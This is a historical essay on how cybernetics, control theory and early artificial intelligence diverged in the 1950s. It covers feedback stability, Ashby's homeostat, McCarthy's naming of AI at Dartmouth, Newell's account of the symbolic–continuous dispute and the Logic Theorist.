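# The 1950s split between cybernetics and artificial intelligence, and its effect on AI safety research

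## What were cybernetics, control theory and artificial intelligence in the early 1950s?

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his colleagues gave it that name in 1947. Control theory, the mathematics of choosing a system's inputs so that it behaves as wanted, is older and practised mainly by engineers. Artificial intelligence (AI) got its name only in 1955, when John McCarthy used the phrase in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Over the next fifteen years, AI researchers and cyberneticians came to use different mathematics, work in different departments and attend different conferences.

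AI safety, or research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, is a much younger field. One of its main concerns is that a capable machine might pursue a goal its makers did not intend. Cyberneticians and control engineers had long studied how machines reach goals and how they miss them, so the split may have cut safety researchers off from useful work. Whether it did depends a good deal on what the fields were before they separated. In the early 1950s they overlapped more than their later names suggest.

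### Feedback, gain and stability

Cyberneticians and control engineers shared one central idea, feedback. In a feedback system, the result of an action is measured and used to choose the next action. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) gave the example of a ship's steam-powered steering engine. The steam valves opened when the tiller's position did not match the wheel's, and the tiller's movement closed them as the difference shrank. If friction held the tiller back, the valves stayed open and more steam flowed, so the tiller responded to the wheel in much the same way whatever the load.

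A little arithmetic brings out both the use of feedback and its danger. Suppose some quantity is off target by an error x, and at every step a device measures the error and subtracts K times its size. The next error is then x − Kx, or (1 − K)x. Engineers call K the gain. Starting from an error of 10:

| Gain K | Each error is multiplied by | Successive errors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | shrinks steadily |
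| 1.5 | −0.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25 | swings from side to side, but shrinks |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 10, −15, 22.5, −33.75 | swings and grows |

A gain K of exactly 1 removes the error in a single step. Above 1 the device overcorrects, and above 2 each correction is more than twice the error, so the error grows. The system is stable only when K is between 0 and 2. A negative K, which an engineer gets by reversing the wires, makes the error grow from the first step.

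Delay lowers the highest safe gain, from 2 to 1 if the device acts on a measurement one step old. The next error then equals the current error minus K times the previous one, so a gain of 1.5, which was harmless in the table, now produces errors of 10, 10, −5, −20, −12.5, 17.5, 36.25 and so on. Engineers could not simply keep K small, because weak correction leaves a machine slow and easily disturbed by changes in its load. They wanted as much gain as possible without oscillation, so they had to know where oscillation began, and stability became their main question.

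Engineers had long asked when a feedback system would be stable. Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control* follows the problem from the governors on James Watt's steam engines, which regulated speed with spinning weights and were prone to "hunting", a persistent surging around the intended speed. In 1868 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell derived the conditions under which a simple model of a governor settles down. Edward Routh in England and Adolf Hurwitz in Zurich later independently found a test that works for more complicated models. Telephone engineers then met the same problem in amplifiers. Harold Black of Bell Labs realised in 1927 that feeding an amplifier's output back against its input would reduce distortion, and he asked his colleague Harry Nyquist when such a circuit would be stable. Nyquist's criterion, published in 1932, needed only measurements of how the circuit responded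 at different frequencies, so engineers could apply it without an equation for the circuit.

For some years hardly anyone noticed that servomechanisms (motors that use feedback to hold a commanded position) and feedback amplifiers posed the same problem. Harold Hazen of MIT published a theory of servomechanisms in 1934 without any stability analysis. In Bissell's judgement, Hazen and nearly all his contemporaries missed how closely the two devices resemble each other.

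### From gun-aiming to a theory of purpose

The Second World War brought the specialists together. Aircraft had become so fast that gunners had to aim where a plane would be when the shell arrived, and a typical manually controlled anti-aircraft system could require up to 14 operators. The American government paid groups at MIT and Bell Labs to automate the work.

To predict the plane's track, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow treated it as a statistical series and looked for the apparatus that would minimize the average squared error of its forecasts. They met a difficulty similar to the one in the arithmetic above. The better an apparatus followed a smooth curve, the more easily a slight roughness in the track made it oscillate. The predictor did not succeed as a weapon. Wiener reported that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special equipment for predicting curved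 flight, although the mathematics proved useful elsewhere.

The work's lasting contribution came from studying the people in the system. The gunner and the pilot both affected where the shell and the plane went, so Wiener and Bigelow needed to describe human action in terms that would also fit a motor. They guessed that voluntary movement depends on feedback. Someone reaching for a pencil keeps reducing the amount by which it is not yet picked up, without commanding individual muscles. If so, excessive feedback in the nervous system should make a patient overshoot and oscillate, like a badly adjusted steering engine. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether such a condition existed. He immediately said that it did, and that doctors called it purpose tremor and often found it in patients with injuries to the cerebellum.

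*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed classifying behaviour by what an observer can see from outside, whatever the behaving thing is made of. A clock runs in an orderly way but has no purpose in the paper's sense, since it moves towards no final condition. A torpedo that homes on its target does have a purpose, because the remaining error between torpedo and target controls the steering. Teleology, the explanation of things by their goals, had fallen into disrepute because it seemed to require a cause that comes after its effect. The paper redefined teleological behaviour as behaviour controlled by negative feedback, which opposes the error. This definition doesn't require a later cause, because the error already exists when it controls the behaviour.

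"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" counts an act as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, a definition the paper itself describes as vague. It also states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, yet it allows for purposeful acts without it, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too quick to be corrected. The two statements are consistent only if a single look at the frog beforehand counts as feedback. Still, the paper gave engineers and physiologists a common vocabulary. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, points out that negative feedback was already familiar in engineering, and traces the founding of cybernetics to the decision to generalise it as far as possible, across machines, animals and people.

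### The neuron as a switch

In the same year the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts published a different account of the nervous system. Their model neuron has only two states, firing and not firing. It fires when the number of inputs firing within a short interval reaches a threshold, unless an inhibiting input prevents it. A neuron with two inputs, A and B, fires only if A *and* B fire when its threshold is two, but fires if A *or* B does when its threshold is one. An inhibiting input supplies *not*.

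*A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) showed that propositional logic can describe the behaviour of every net of such neurons, with some extra logical tools for nets that contain loops. It also showed that, for any logical expression that meets certain conditions, one can find a net that behaves as the expression describes. Pitts came to MIT that autumn to work with Wiener, who showed him vacuum tubes and explained that they were ideal for building his nets in hardware.

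Cybernetics drew on logic as well as feedback, though logic is often credited only to AI researchers. The historian Abraham notes in *(Physio)logical Circuits* that historians and scientists often call the McCulloch–Pitts paper a landmark of cybernetics and also treat it as fundamental to cognitive science. Wiener named Leibniz the patron saint of cybernetics because of Leibniz's hopes for a universal symbolism and a calculus of reasoning.

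### The Macy conferences and Wiener's book

The movement took shape at ten meetings held between 1946 and 1953, funded by the Josiah Macy Foundation and chaired by McCulloch. The American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences* gives the attendance and topics of each. About twenty regular members attended the first, including the mathematician John von Neumann and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. Von Neumann described the state of digital computers, the physiologist Rafael Lorente de Nó described the state of neurophysiology, and Wiener spoke on self-regulating machines.

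For three years the group had no settled name for its subject. The organisers began with "Feedback Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems in Biological and Social Systems" and changed the title twice before 1949. That year Heinz von Foerster, newly appointed to edit the proceedings, found the title too long and suggested Wiener's word, "cybernetics", and Wiener left the room to hide his tears.

Wiener derived "cybernetics" from the Greek for steersman, partly to honour Maxwell's article on governors, since "governor" has the same root. His 1948 book brought together feedback, the statistics of messages, computing machines and the nervous system. Information linked these subjects, and Wiener measured it in decisions between two equally likely alternatives. McCulloch made the same point in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, where he said that the problem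 in both organisms and machines was one of signals travelling in closed paths, and that the energy involved did not matter. Wiener was more cautious about applying cybernetics to society than his later reputation might suggest. When Bateson and Mead urged him to turn to social problems, he declined, arguing that social statistics never run for long enough under constant conditions.

The meetings were quarrelsome. The geneticist Max Delbrück, a guest in 1948, later called the discussion "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane". Wiener and von Neumann had stopped coming by 1951. When the series ended, McCulloch summarised what the participants agreed on, and the most notable point was that "we have learned to know one another a bit better".

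### Ashby's homeostat

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, attended only once, in March 1952, and presented his homeostat, the machine that best shows what cyberneticians meant by adaptation. He built it from military surplus parts, in four identical units. He later stated the law of requisite variety, which is that the range of responses open to a regulator limits what it can achieve.

Each unit had a pivoted magnet attached to a wire that dipped into a trough of water. The unit sent the other three units a current roughly proportional to the magnet's distance from its central position. This current passed through coils that turned their magnets, which changed their currents in turn, so a push on one magnet disturbed all four. Each connection had settings that determined its direction and strength. With some settings the magnets returned to the centre after a push, and with others they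 moved further away.

The machine's novelty was that it changed its own settings when it became unstable. If a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and a stepping switch moved that unit to a new setting. Each switch had 25 settings, whose values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switch kept changing the setting until one happened to bring the magnet back, at which point the relay opened and the setting stayed. The four switches allowed 390,625 combinations of settings. In one trial Ashby reversed a connection by hand, and the first new setting restored stability. When he reversed it again, three settings failed before the fourth worked.

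In the earlier arithmetic, an ordinary regulator has a fixed K, and the homeostat drew a new K whenever x grew too large. Ashby compared it with an automatic pilot. If a mechanic wired an ordinary automatic pilot backwards, it would roll the aircraft further and further over, whereas a homeostat would change its connections until the roll stopped. He called this property ultrastability. According to Haug (2016), in *The Thinking Machine*, Wiener thought it "one of the great philosophical contributions of the present day", and magazines and radio programmes promoted the device as an artificial brain. Bigelow and Pitts pressed Ashby to explain in what sense it learned. They had reason to, because the machine kept no record of which settings had worked in which circumstances and had to draw blindly again after each new disturbance.

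### Analog and digital machines

The homeostat was an analog machine, meaning that it represented quantities by other quantities that vary smoothly, in this case angles and currents. The differential analyzer, which Vannevar Bush developed at MIT to solve differential equations, was also analog. A digital machine represents quantities by choices among separate alternatives, as a desk calculator does with the teeth of its wheels. Wiener called the two kinds "analogy" and "numerical" machines and explained why the digital kind is better when accuracy matters. Recording one of 1,024 values on a single scale means making about 1,023 divisions accurately. Ten two-position switches can distinguish the same 1,024 values, and each needs only one division, so Wiener counted 10 divisions instead of 1,023.

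As early as 1940, Wiener sent Bush a memorandum recommending computing machines that were numerical, electronic and binary, and that ran without human intervention from data entry to final result. Cyberneticists were therefore divided among themselves over analog and digital, and the distinction did not separate their field from others. At the Macy conferences the physiologist Ralph Gerard argued repeatedly, against McCulloch and Pitts, that the brain was more analog than digital, and in 1950 the argument frustrated many participants.

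### A movement, a profession and some programs

The people working on cybernetics, control theory and artificial intelligence had different aims and answered to different people. Cybernetics was a cross-disciplinary movement with famous members and a popular book, but Haug notes that only a few universities ever gave it a department.

Control engineering was a profession whose customers wanted guns, autopilots and chemical plants to work as intended, and its engineers did not need a view about the brain to do this work. They already knew about feedback before Wiener wrote about it. He took the term from them and referred his readers to a textbook by LeRoy MacColl of Bell Labs. MIT's *The First Dozen Control Books in English* includes seven titles dated 1945 or earlier, before the word "cybernetics" existed. Bissell describes how American engineering societies reorganised around servomechanisms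 and feedback after the war, and how international conferences on control were held from 1951.

The third activity, programming digital computers to solve problems that seem to need intelligence, was hardly a field yet. In 1950 Claude Shannon of Bell Labs published a scheme for a chess program, and Alan Turing asked in the journal *Mind* whether machines can think. Christopher Strachey had a draughts program running in Manchester by 1952, and Arthur Samuel was working on one at IBM. This work had ties to cybernetics. Shannon attended three of the Macy conferences, and Wiener had discussed the basic ideas of cybernetics with Turing in England in 1947. In a 1961 preface, Wiener treated Samuel's program as an example of his own subject. The program scored positions by weighted features, such as the number and mobility of the pieces, and revised the weights according to won and lost games, a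 feedback loop that a control engineer would have recognised. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat Samuel.

No single name covered all the research on thinking machines. Journalists liked "artificial brain" and "electronic brain". A 1951 Paris volume was titled, in translation, "Calculating Machines and Human Thought". Ashby contributed a paper on the homeostat to it, according to the bibliography at ashby.info, and in 1952 he published on whether a "mechanical chess-player" could outplay its designer. He had also used "self-organizing" in 1947, which was the term's first sustained use in print according to the annotated bibliography *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*. Wiener wrote of "learning machines", and mathematicians tended to prefer "automata". Shannon and McCarthy chose that last word for a collection they edited, *Automata Studies*, which appeared in 1956 with a chapter by Ashby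 on the design of an "intelligence-amplifier".

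## Why did John McCarthy avoid the word "cybernetics" in 1955?

More than thirty years later, in his *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield* (1989), McCarthy wrote that he had avoided the word because the concentration of cybernetics on analog feedback seemed misguided to him, and because he wanted neither to accept Norbert Wiener as a guru nor to argue with him. He did not mention cybernetics in three other accounts of how he chose the name "artificial intelligence". In two of these, he traced the name to his annoyance over *Automata Studies*, the collection he edited with Claude Shannon.

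### From *Automata Studies* to a proposal

McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, who had met as mathematics graduate students at Princeton, worked at Bell Labs in the summer of 1952 on their own approaches to machine intelligence, with Shannon's support. McCarthy and Shannon then began asking researchers for papers. McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that Shannon wanted a modest title for the collection, which ruled out any phrase suggesting machine intelligence.

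McCarthy had hoped the volume would contain papers on intelligent machines, but many contributors wrote only about automata. In mathematics, an automaton is an idealised machine whose next state depends on its present state and its input. He found many of the papers "pedestrian". He was fairer to them in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), acknowledging that the volume included Stephen Kleene's paper, which became the most famous early work on automata, "so I really didn't have any right to complain".

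At Princeton, McCarthy had thought of representing a brain and its environment as automata, and John von Neumann urged him to write the idea up. McCarthy decided against it because he could not see how to represent knowledge in the structure of an automaton. Cyberneticians were also studying machines that interacted with their surroundings, so he had tried something close to their approach before giving it up.

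By early 1955, McCarthy was an assistant professor at Dartmouth College. Kline's *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2011) draws on unpublished archives to describe what happened next. In February, McCarthy asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer seminar, and in June he and Shannon met Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research. Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* lists the participants they suggested to him. The suggestions included Ashby, who had built the homeostat, and possibly the British information theorist Donald MacKay.

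McCarthy spent that summer at IBM in Poughkeepsie, in the department of Nathaniel Rochester, who had helped to design the company's 701 computer. Rochester, Minsky and Shannon joined him in a proposal dated 31 August. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, asked for ten men to work together for two months. They started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They listed seven problems:

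1. programming computers to simulate the higher functions of the brain
2. programming a computer to use a language
3. arranging model neurons so that they form concepts
4. measuring how much calculation a problem requires
5. machines that improve themselves
6. forming abstractions from sensory and other data
7. the part that randomness plays in creative thinking

The proposal covers much of the subject matter of cybernetics without using the words "cybernetics" or "feedback" or mentioning Wiener. The four organisers credited Walter Pitts and Warren McCulloch, among others, with earlier work on neuron nets. Shannon planned to study networks in which information flows round closed loops, and noted that delay becomes very important in them, as control engineers already knew. Minsky described a machine that receives only a signal of success or failure and varies its responses until it succeeds.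 He called this "goal-seeking" behaviour and thought it would be painfully slow unless the machine could also form abstractions. He wanted the machine to build a model of its environment and try out solutions there before acting.

McCarthy's own plan was the furthest from cybernetics. He wrote that a machine would not develop very complicated behaviour by applying trial and error directly to the relation between sensory data and movement. It had to apply trial and error at a higher level, to conjectures it could put into words and test. He therefore proposed to build an artificial language, as concise as English, in which a computer could make conjectures and refer to its own progress.

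### Who came, and for how long

The four asked for $13,500, and the foundation gave them $7,500. Morison told McCarthy that his colleagues found "this new field of mathematical models for thought" difficult to grasp and were willing to make only "a modest gamble".

In May 1956 McCarthy sent Morison the names of eleven people who planned to attend, six of them for the whole summer. The six included MacKay and Julian Bigelow, Wiener's wartime collaborator. McCarthy is unlikely to have planned to spend two months with Bigelow if he wanted nothing to do with cyberneticians.

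MacKay never arrived, and McCarthy later lost his list of those who did. Two participants' notes fill much of the gap. Ray Solomonoff, a physicist by training who was working on a general theory of prediction, listed twenty attendees. Rochester sent Trenchard More in his place for three weeks, and More's *Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Report on the 5th and 6th Week* (1956) covers the two weeks in which More took attendance. Grace Solomonoff concludes from these notes that the project ran for about eight weeks, from 18 June to 17 August, and that only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed for all of it. Between three and about eight people came to a typical session.

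Three cyberneticians attended the Dartmouth workshop. Ashby was there on 23 and 24 July and gave a talk on the 23rd. McCulloch heard a lecture by Ray Solomonoff on 10 July and returned on 24 July. More's notes also mention McCulloch discussing Turing machines on 25 July, but More did not mark him present that day, so one of the two dates is probably wrong. Bigelow gave his opinion of a proposed chess project on 7 August and led a discussion on 15 August. Most other participants' visits were also short. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whose program for proving theorems in logic was the most advanced work presented, came for only a few days.

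Both note-takers wrote down Ashby's description of the homeostat. Its weaknesses, according to the notes, were that it had no memory of earlier solutions and that the time it needed grew exponentially with the number of units. Each additional unit with its own 25-setting switch would have multiplied the number of combinations by 25, so a fifth would have raised it from 390,625 to 9,765,625.

This was the fourth problem in the proposal, where McCarthy and his colleagues pointed out that trying every possible answer in order is inefficient. According to Ray Solomonoff's notes, McCarthy thought the only real problem was how to speed up the search, and Ashby agreed but had fewer ideas. In the notes, Bigelow also sides with McCarthy in an argument. McCarthy and Bigelow were wary of talking vaguely and hoping to translate it into machine language later, while Minsky was happy to start with intuitions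 and gradually make them concrete.

Wiener's name appears near the end of More's list of people who attended or were suggested. Ray Solomonoff's list of attendees does not include Wiener.

### Four accounts of the name

McCarthy explained the choice of "artificial intelligence" on at least four occasions. McCarthy's *The Dartmouth Workshop* (2006) is the third of them:

| Year | Occasion | What McCarthy said about the name |
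|---|---|---|
| 1987 | A recollection of the Dartmouth project | After the modest title and pedestrian papers of *Automata Studies*, he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast" |
| 1989 | The review of Bloomfield's book | One reason was to escape association with cybernetics, because of its analog feedback and because of Wiener |
| 2006 | A second account of the project | The flag again: too few of the *Automata Studies* papers had dealt with intelligent behaviour, and he wanted to focus the participants' attention |
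| 2007 | The museum interview | "I had to call it something" |

The accounts of why McCarthy chose "artificial intelligence" are compatible, because he described the escape from cybernetics as "one of the reasons". He found "automata" too timid and associated "cybernetics" with Norbert Wiener. He also thought he had heard "artificial intelligence" before, but neither he nor anyone else ever found where.

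The review is the only one of the four in which McCarthy was arguing with someone. Brian Bloomfield had edited a volume of philosophical and sociological essays on AI, and one contributor, J. Schopman, had listed earlier thinkers who influenced the field's founders. McCarthy replied that many of them had not influenced him "except negatively". He added, on Minsky's word, that neither Wiener nor von Neumann had influenced Minsky, who knew both men and disagreed with their ideas. Minsky did acknowledge the influence of McCulloch, Pitts and the mathematical biologist Nicolas Rashevsky. McCulloch had chaired the Macy conferences, so Minsky's denial covers Wiener's part of cybernetics but not the part concerned with logic and neurons. McCarthy also wrote in the review that his approach and Minsky's were quite different from McCulloch's, which may be truer of Minsky's later approach than of his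 early one.

McCarthy also said that the new idea of 1956 was to pursue intelligent machines by programming computers rather than building special devices. He thought this idea was first emphasized publicly at Dartmouth, and that Wiener, von Neumann, McCulloch, Ashby and MacKay had not thought in those terms. He credited Alan Turing with making the point in print in 1950. But when he asked the members of a historical panel, perhaps in 1979, whether they had read Turing's paper early in their work, none said they had.

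The first item in the 1955 proposal supports him on programming. The organisers argued that if a machine can do a job, a programmer can make a computer simulate that machine, and that the main obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs, not the capacity of computers. But this is not an argument against feedback, because a programmer can make a computer simulate a homeostat or a net of neurons just as it can simulate a logician. Rochester had already run simulated neuron nets on IBM's computers.

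### Testing the story against the papers of 1955 and 1956

McCarthy's memory for detail was fallible. In 1987 he recalled asking the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000, but the request was for $13,500. He also believed that Oliver Selfridge of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had signed the proposal, but Selfridge was not one of the four signatories. McCarthy warned that he had not looked at any documents and that the job needed a historian.

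Documents from the time contain little direct evidence of his motives. Grace Solomonoff, who had copies of the foundation's file on the project and interviewed McCarthy, gives the same reasons for the name as the review, but she cites a later history, not a letter from 1955. If McCarthy had told Morison that he was avoiding cybernetics, she would probably have quoted it. The documents can still show whether his two complaints fit what he was doing at the time.

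The complaint about analog feedback is only partly fair. It misdescribes cybernetics as a whole, since Wiener had recommended digital computing machines in 1940 and McCulloch and Pitts had modeled neurons as switches. It fits Ashby's homeostat better. McCarthy's objection in the proposal to trial and error between sensing and movement would apply to that machine, and it shows that he already disagreed with some of what cyberneticians did. But he did not object to feedback as such. A program that tests a conjecture and uses the result to choose the next one is itself a feedback system. He also wrote nothing about analog machines in 1955. By his own account, he had hardly thought about using computers for AI before that year, and he became committed to the idea during the summer at IBM. His preference for programs over analog devices was therefore at most a few months old when he signed the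 proposal, and he may have remembered it in the 1980s as firmer than it was.

The complaint about Wiener has better support. After the workshop, McCarthy circulated a list of 47 people interested in "the artificial intelligence problem". It includes Ashby, McCulloch, MacKay and Bigelow, as well as six members of MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics and Hartley Rogers of Wiener's own department, mathematics. Wiener is missing, though he was the most famous man in the field and worked in the same buildings as many of the others. He may simply have shown no interest, and his break with McCulloch a few years earlier gave any organiser a reason to keep the two apart. Still, the omission is what one would expect from someone who didn't want to argue with him. McCarthy's admission is also more credible because it is unflattering. A scientist inventing a motive after the fact would more likely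 choose a technical disagreement than the wish to avoid an older colleague.

This evidence suggests that McCarthy was distancing himself from Wiener and the term "cybernetics", but not excluding cyberneticians. His guest list is consistent with Kline's description of the relationships between cybernetics, automata studies and AI in the 1950s as complex. His disappointment with *Automata Studies* is the better documented of his reasons, because he mentioned it more than once and the volume was published under that title. The evidence that he wanted to avoid cybernetics is one late statement and some suggestive omissions. He probably did want to avoid it, but writers sometimes draw stronger conclusions from this than the evidence supports.

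### What the name could do

"Cybernetics" was a real alternative to "artificial intelligence" in 1955. In 1950, Ray Solomonoff had told a girlfriend that cybernetics, by which he meant thinking machines, had been his chief interest for four or five years. Solomonoff, at least, would have understood what the Dartmouth summer project was about if McCarthy had used the word.

Wiener had named cybernetics after steering, which is a way of reaching a goal, and feedback was part of its definition. McCarthy named artificial intelligence after the result. On the list he circulated in 1956, he defined the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. A homeostat, a neuron net or a logic program could all qualify. Feedback became one method among several, and a student could enter the field without learning control theory.

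McCarthy credited the name "artificial intelligence" with practical effects. In *The Dartmouth Conference*, he recalled that when he and Minsky told Jerome Wiesner of MIT in 1958 that they wanted an artificial intelligence laboratory, Wiesner responded with enthusiasm instead of a blank stare. His longer account to the Computer History Museum makes luck look more important. They met Wiesner, the head of the Research Laboratory of Electronics, in a corridor and asked for a room, a secretary, two programmers and a key punch. Wiesner also offered them six graduate students. He had already promised to support the students from a large military contract and did not know what to do with them.

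Other people used other names for the same work. Newell and Simon, who had as many results to present at Dartmouth as anyone, called theirs "complex information processing" for some years after 1956. Trenchard More never liked either "artificial" or "intelligence". In Britain, a 1958 symposium on the subject was called "Mechanization of Thought Processes".

The new name also did not settle which research counted as AI. In *Conjoined Twins*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh describes early AI as a brand that researchers at a few elite institutions used to win support. It covered existing work on automata and neural networks, although neural networks were already established within cybernetics. Neuron nets were third on the 1955 proposal's list of topics. Haigh dates the field's firm boundaries to the 1960s, when its leaders, by then based in computer science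 programmes and their laboratories, excluded some of the topics they had inherited.

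## What did the two groups disagree about, and when did they separate?

Haigh's date for AI's firm boundaries, the 1960s, agrees with the recollection of Allen Newell, a founder of symbolic AI. Symbolic AI describes intelligence as a program that manipulates symbols by rules. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Newell (1983) put the separation between about 1955 and 1965 and traced it to four disputes that merged into one. He warned readers that he was "not just a participant but a partisan", and admitted that some of his dates might be speculative and that a dispute is at best a visible sign of what many scientists believed, not a cause. His history is still the best place to start, because he stated which quarrel separated AI from which field.

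### Four disputes that became one

Newell's central dispute was over whether to describe intelligence using continuous or symbolic systems. The state of a continuous system consists of smoothly varying quantities, such as voltages or connection strengths, and its laws may be differential equations or statistical rules. The state of a symbolic system is a set of symbols and the structures that hold them, such as lists, and its law is a program. Newell thought the choice had a profound effect on a science, because researchers can compare theories that use the same kind of system but hardly ever theories that use different kinds. The kind they know also shapes their sense of which problems matter and which they can solve.

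The other three disputes lined up with this one:

| Subject of the dispute | AI researchers chose | Their rivals chose | Field from which it split AI, according to Newell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | symbolic | continuous | cybernetics |
| Kind of task | problem-solving | recognition | pattern recognition |
| Source of ideas | psychology | neurophysiology | cybernetics |
| Aim | performance | learning | pattern recognition |

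Pattern recognition means getting machines to identify things such as printed letters, speech sounds and shapes. The people who used continuous systems concentrated on it, while AI researchers wrote programs that played games, proved theorems and solved puzzles. Each group took the tasks that its own systems handled most easily. AI researchers thought recognition was shallow compared with theorem-proving. Meanwhile, a belief developed that higher reasoning was fairly easy to automate and that the real foundation of intelligence lay in what people share with animals. Newell called this belief a myth.

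In Newell's view, AI researchers preferred psychology because they had already chosen symbolic systems. Most psychologists of the time described behaviour as responses to stimuli and had no symbolic theories to offer, so AI researchers brought symbolic systems to them. In the last dispute, AI researchers built programs that performed a difficult task, while their rivals built machines that learned to perform one. Most of the rivals' machines were also highly parallel networks, while most AI programs took one step at a time, but Newell did not remember this difference causing much argument.

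His division of blame is less clear-cut than the table. He wrote that cybernetics had a strong position only on continuous systems and neurophysiology, yet he also placed cyberneticians among those who concentrated on learning. His claim that cybernetics "did not concern itself with problem-solving at all" is too strong, because Ashby had written about a mechanical chess-player in 1952 and an "intelligence-amplifier" in 1956.

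The on-or-off neurons of McCulloch and Pitts do not fit the description of cybernetics as continuous either. Newell treated nets of such neurons as a third kind of system, which had almost died out by the mid-1960s. He guessed that anyone combining logical switches into something larger would only have reinvented the computer program. Critics had meanwhile convinced engineers that the nervous system was too complex to model with switches. If he was right, cybernetics lost the part of its subject closest to AI, and what remained looked more uniformly continuous than the field had been in 1950.

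Newell's history has no close counterpart to McCarthy's complaint about analog feedback. Newell listed a dispute over analog and digital computers, but he said it separated computer science from electrical engineering. He considered the cyberneticians' main argument about feedback, that it allows a machine to have a purpose, settled in the 1940s, and he said AI researchers never reopened it. So in his account nobody in AI argued against feedback. AI researchers left its theory behind when they gave up the mathematics of continuous systems, in which it was written.

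### How the Logic Theorist looked for a proof

The Logic Theorist, which Newell wrote with Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw, is an example of the work they took up instead. They finished simulating it by hand in December 1955, according to *AI Turns Fifty* (Cordeschi, 2007), and a computer printed its first proof in August 1956. *The Logic Theory Machine* (Newell and Simon, 1956), a RAND Corporation paper dated 12 July, described the program while the Dartmouth project was under way.

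The program proved theorems about "and", "or", "not" and "if". It had five axioms, any theorems it had already proved, and three methods based on the rules of inference. It worked backwards, starting from the theorem and looking for something that would imply it. Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, reduced the procedure to four steps:

1. Take the next problem from the problem list. If the list is empty, give up.
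2. Choose the next of the three methods. If none is left, return to step 1.
3. Choose the next axiom or known theorem and apply the method to it. If this solves the problem, stop. If it produces nothing, try the next theorem, and when the theorems run out, return to step 2.
4. If it produces a new subproblem, check whether a known theorem becomes identical to it when other expressions replace the theorem's variables. If so, the proof is complete. If not, add the subproblem to the end of the list and return to step 3.

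The simple theorem "if p, then p" illustrates this. One axiom is "if q, then p or q". Replacing q with p gives "if p, then p or p". The program then only has to get from "p or p" back to "p", so its new subproblem is "if p or p, then p". That is also an axiom, so step 4 ends the search.

Most paths are longer. The axiom "if p or p, then p" remains true with any expression in place of p, including the theorem itself. A program working backwards from the theorem "if p, then p" can therefore reach the subproblem "(if p, then p) or (if p, then p)". Proving this would also prove the theorem, but the subproblem is longer than the original problem and no easier. The program can only put it on the list and come back to it later.

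### State, goal and error

Wiener's steering engine and the Logic Theorist both work towards a goal, but in different ways:

| | Steering engine | Logic Theorist |
|---|---|---|
| State | the position and speed of the tiller | the lists of problems and known theorems, and the program's place in them |
| Goal | the position set by the wheel | a proof of the given theorem |
| Error | the difference between the two positions | no quantity: a problem is either solved or not |
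| Next action | move the tiller so as to reduce the difference | try the next method or theorem |
| Typical failure | oscillation | too many possibilities |

Control theory depends on errors that have a size and a direction. An engineer can multiply such an error by a gain, feed it back and calculate whether it will shrink. When the Logic Theorist fails in an attempt at a proof, the failure rules out one path without indicating which of the others is nearer to a proof, so there is no growing or shrinking error to track. The researcher instead asks how many paths there are. In Minsky's example, a search with 10 choices at each of 20 steps could involve 10²⁰ trials. AI researchers needed ways to prune a search, and a theory of stability did not provide them.

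The program does use feedback in the broad sense, since the result of each attempt determines what it tries next. In 1957, Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote of "obtaining a feedback of the results" to guide the next step. Cordeschi goes further and treats the computer's conditional instruction ("if this is so, continue, otherwise go there") as a way of simulating a feedback device. But almost every useful program contains such instructions, so this is a weak link between AI and control theory.

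Newell and his colleagues also tried to give the program some indication of how close it was to its goal, by adding a test for similarity between expressions and a test that picked out simpler problems. Minsky reported that none of the program's additional devices improved its general efficiency very much. The group's next program, the General Problem Solver, came closer to a steering engine, because it compared its current state with its goal and chose a method according to the difference. However, this difference was a description, such as "the connective is wrong", rather than a number.

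### Teddington, 1958

The two approaches were already distinct before the Dartmouth workshop. At an engineers' symposium on simulating the brain in March 1955, McCulloch suggested the homeostat as a good example of a machine with distributed memory, and Minsky disagreed. At a computer conference the same year, Pitts said that some speakers were imitating the nervous system while Newell preferred to imitate "the hierarchy of final causes traditionally called the mind". Pitts had no doubt that the two approaches would come to the same thing in the end, but Cordeschi, who recounts both exchanges, observes that the gap widened.

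The two groups had not yet separated in November 1958, when both contributed to the National Physical Laboratory's four-day symposium at Teddington, near London. The opening section of the published proceedings, *Mechanisation of Thought Processes*, contains five papers. Minsky wrote on heuristic programming, meaning programs that search using rules of thumb, and McCarthy wrote on programs with common sense. The other three papers were by the cyberneticians MacKay and Ashby and by Albert Uttley, who wrote about how a nervous system might compute conditional probabilities.

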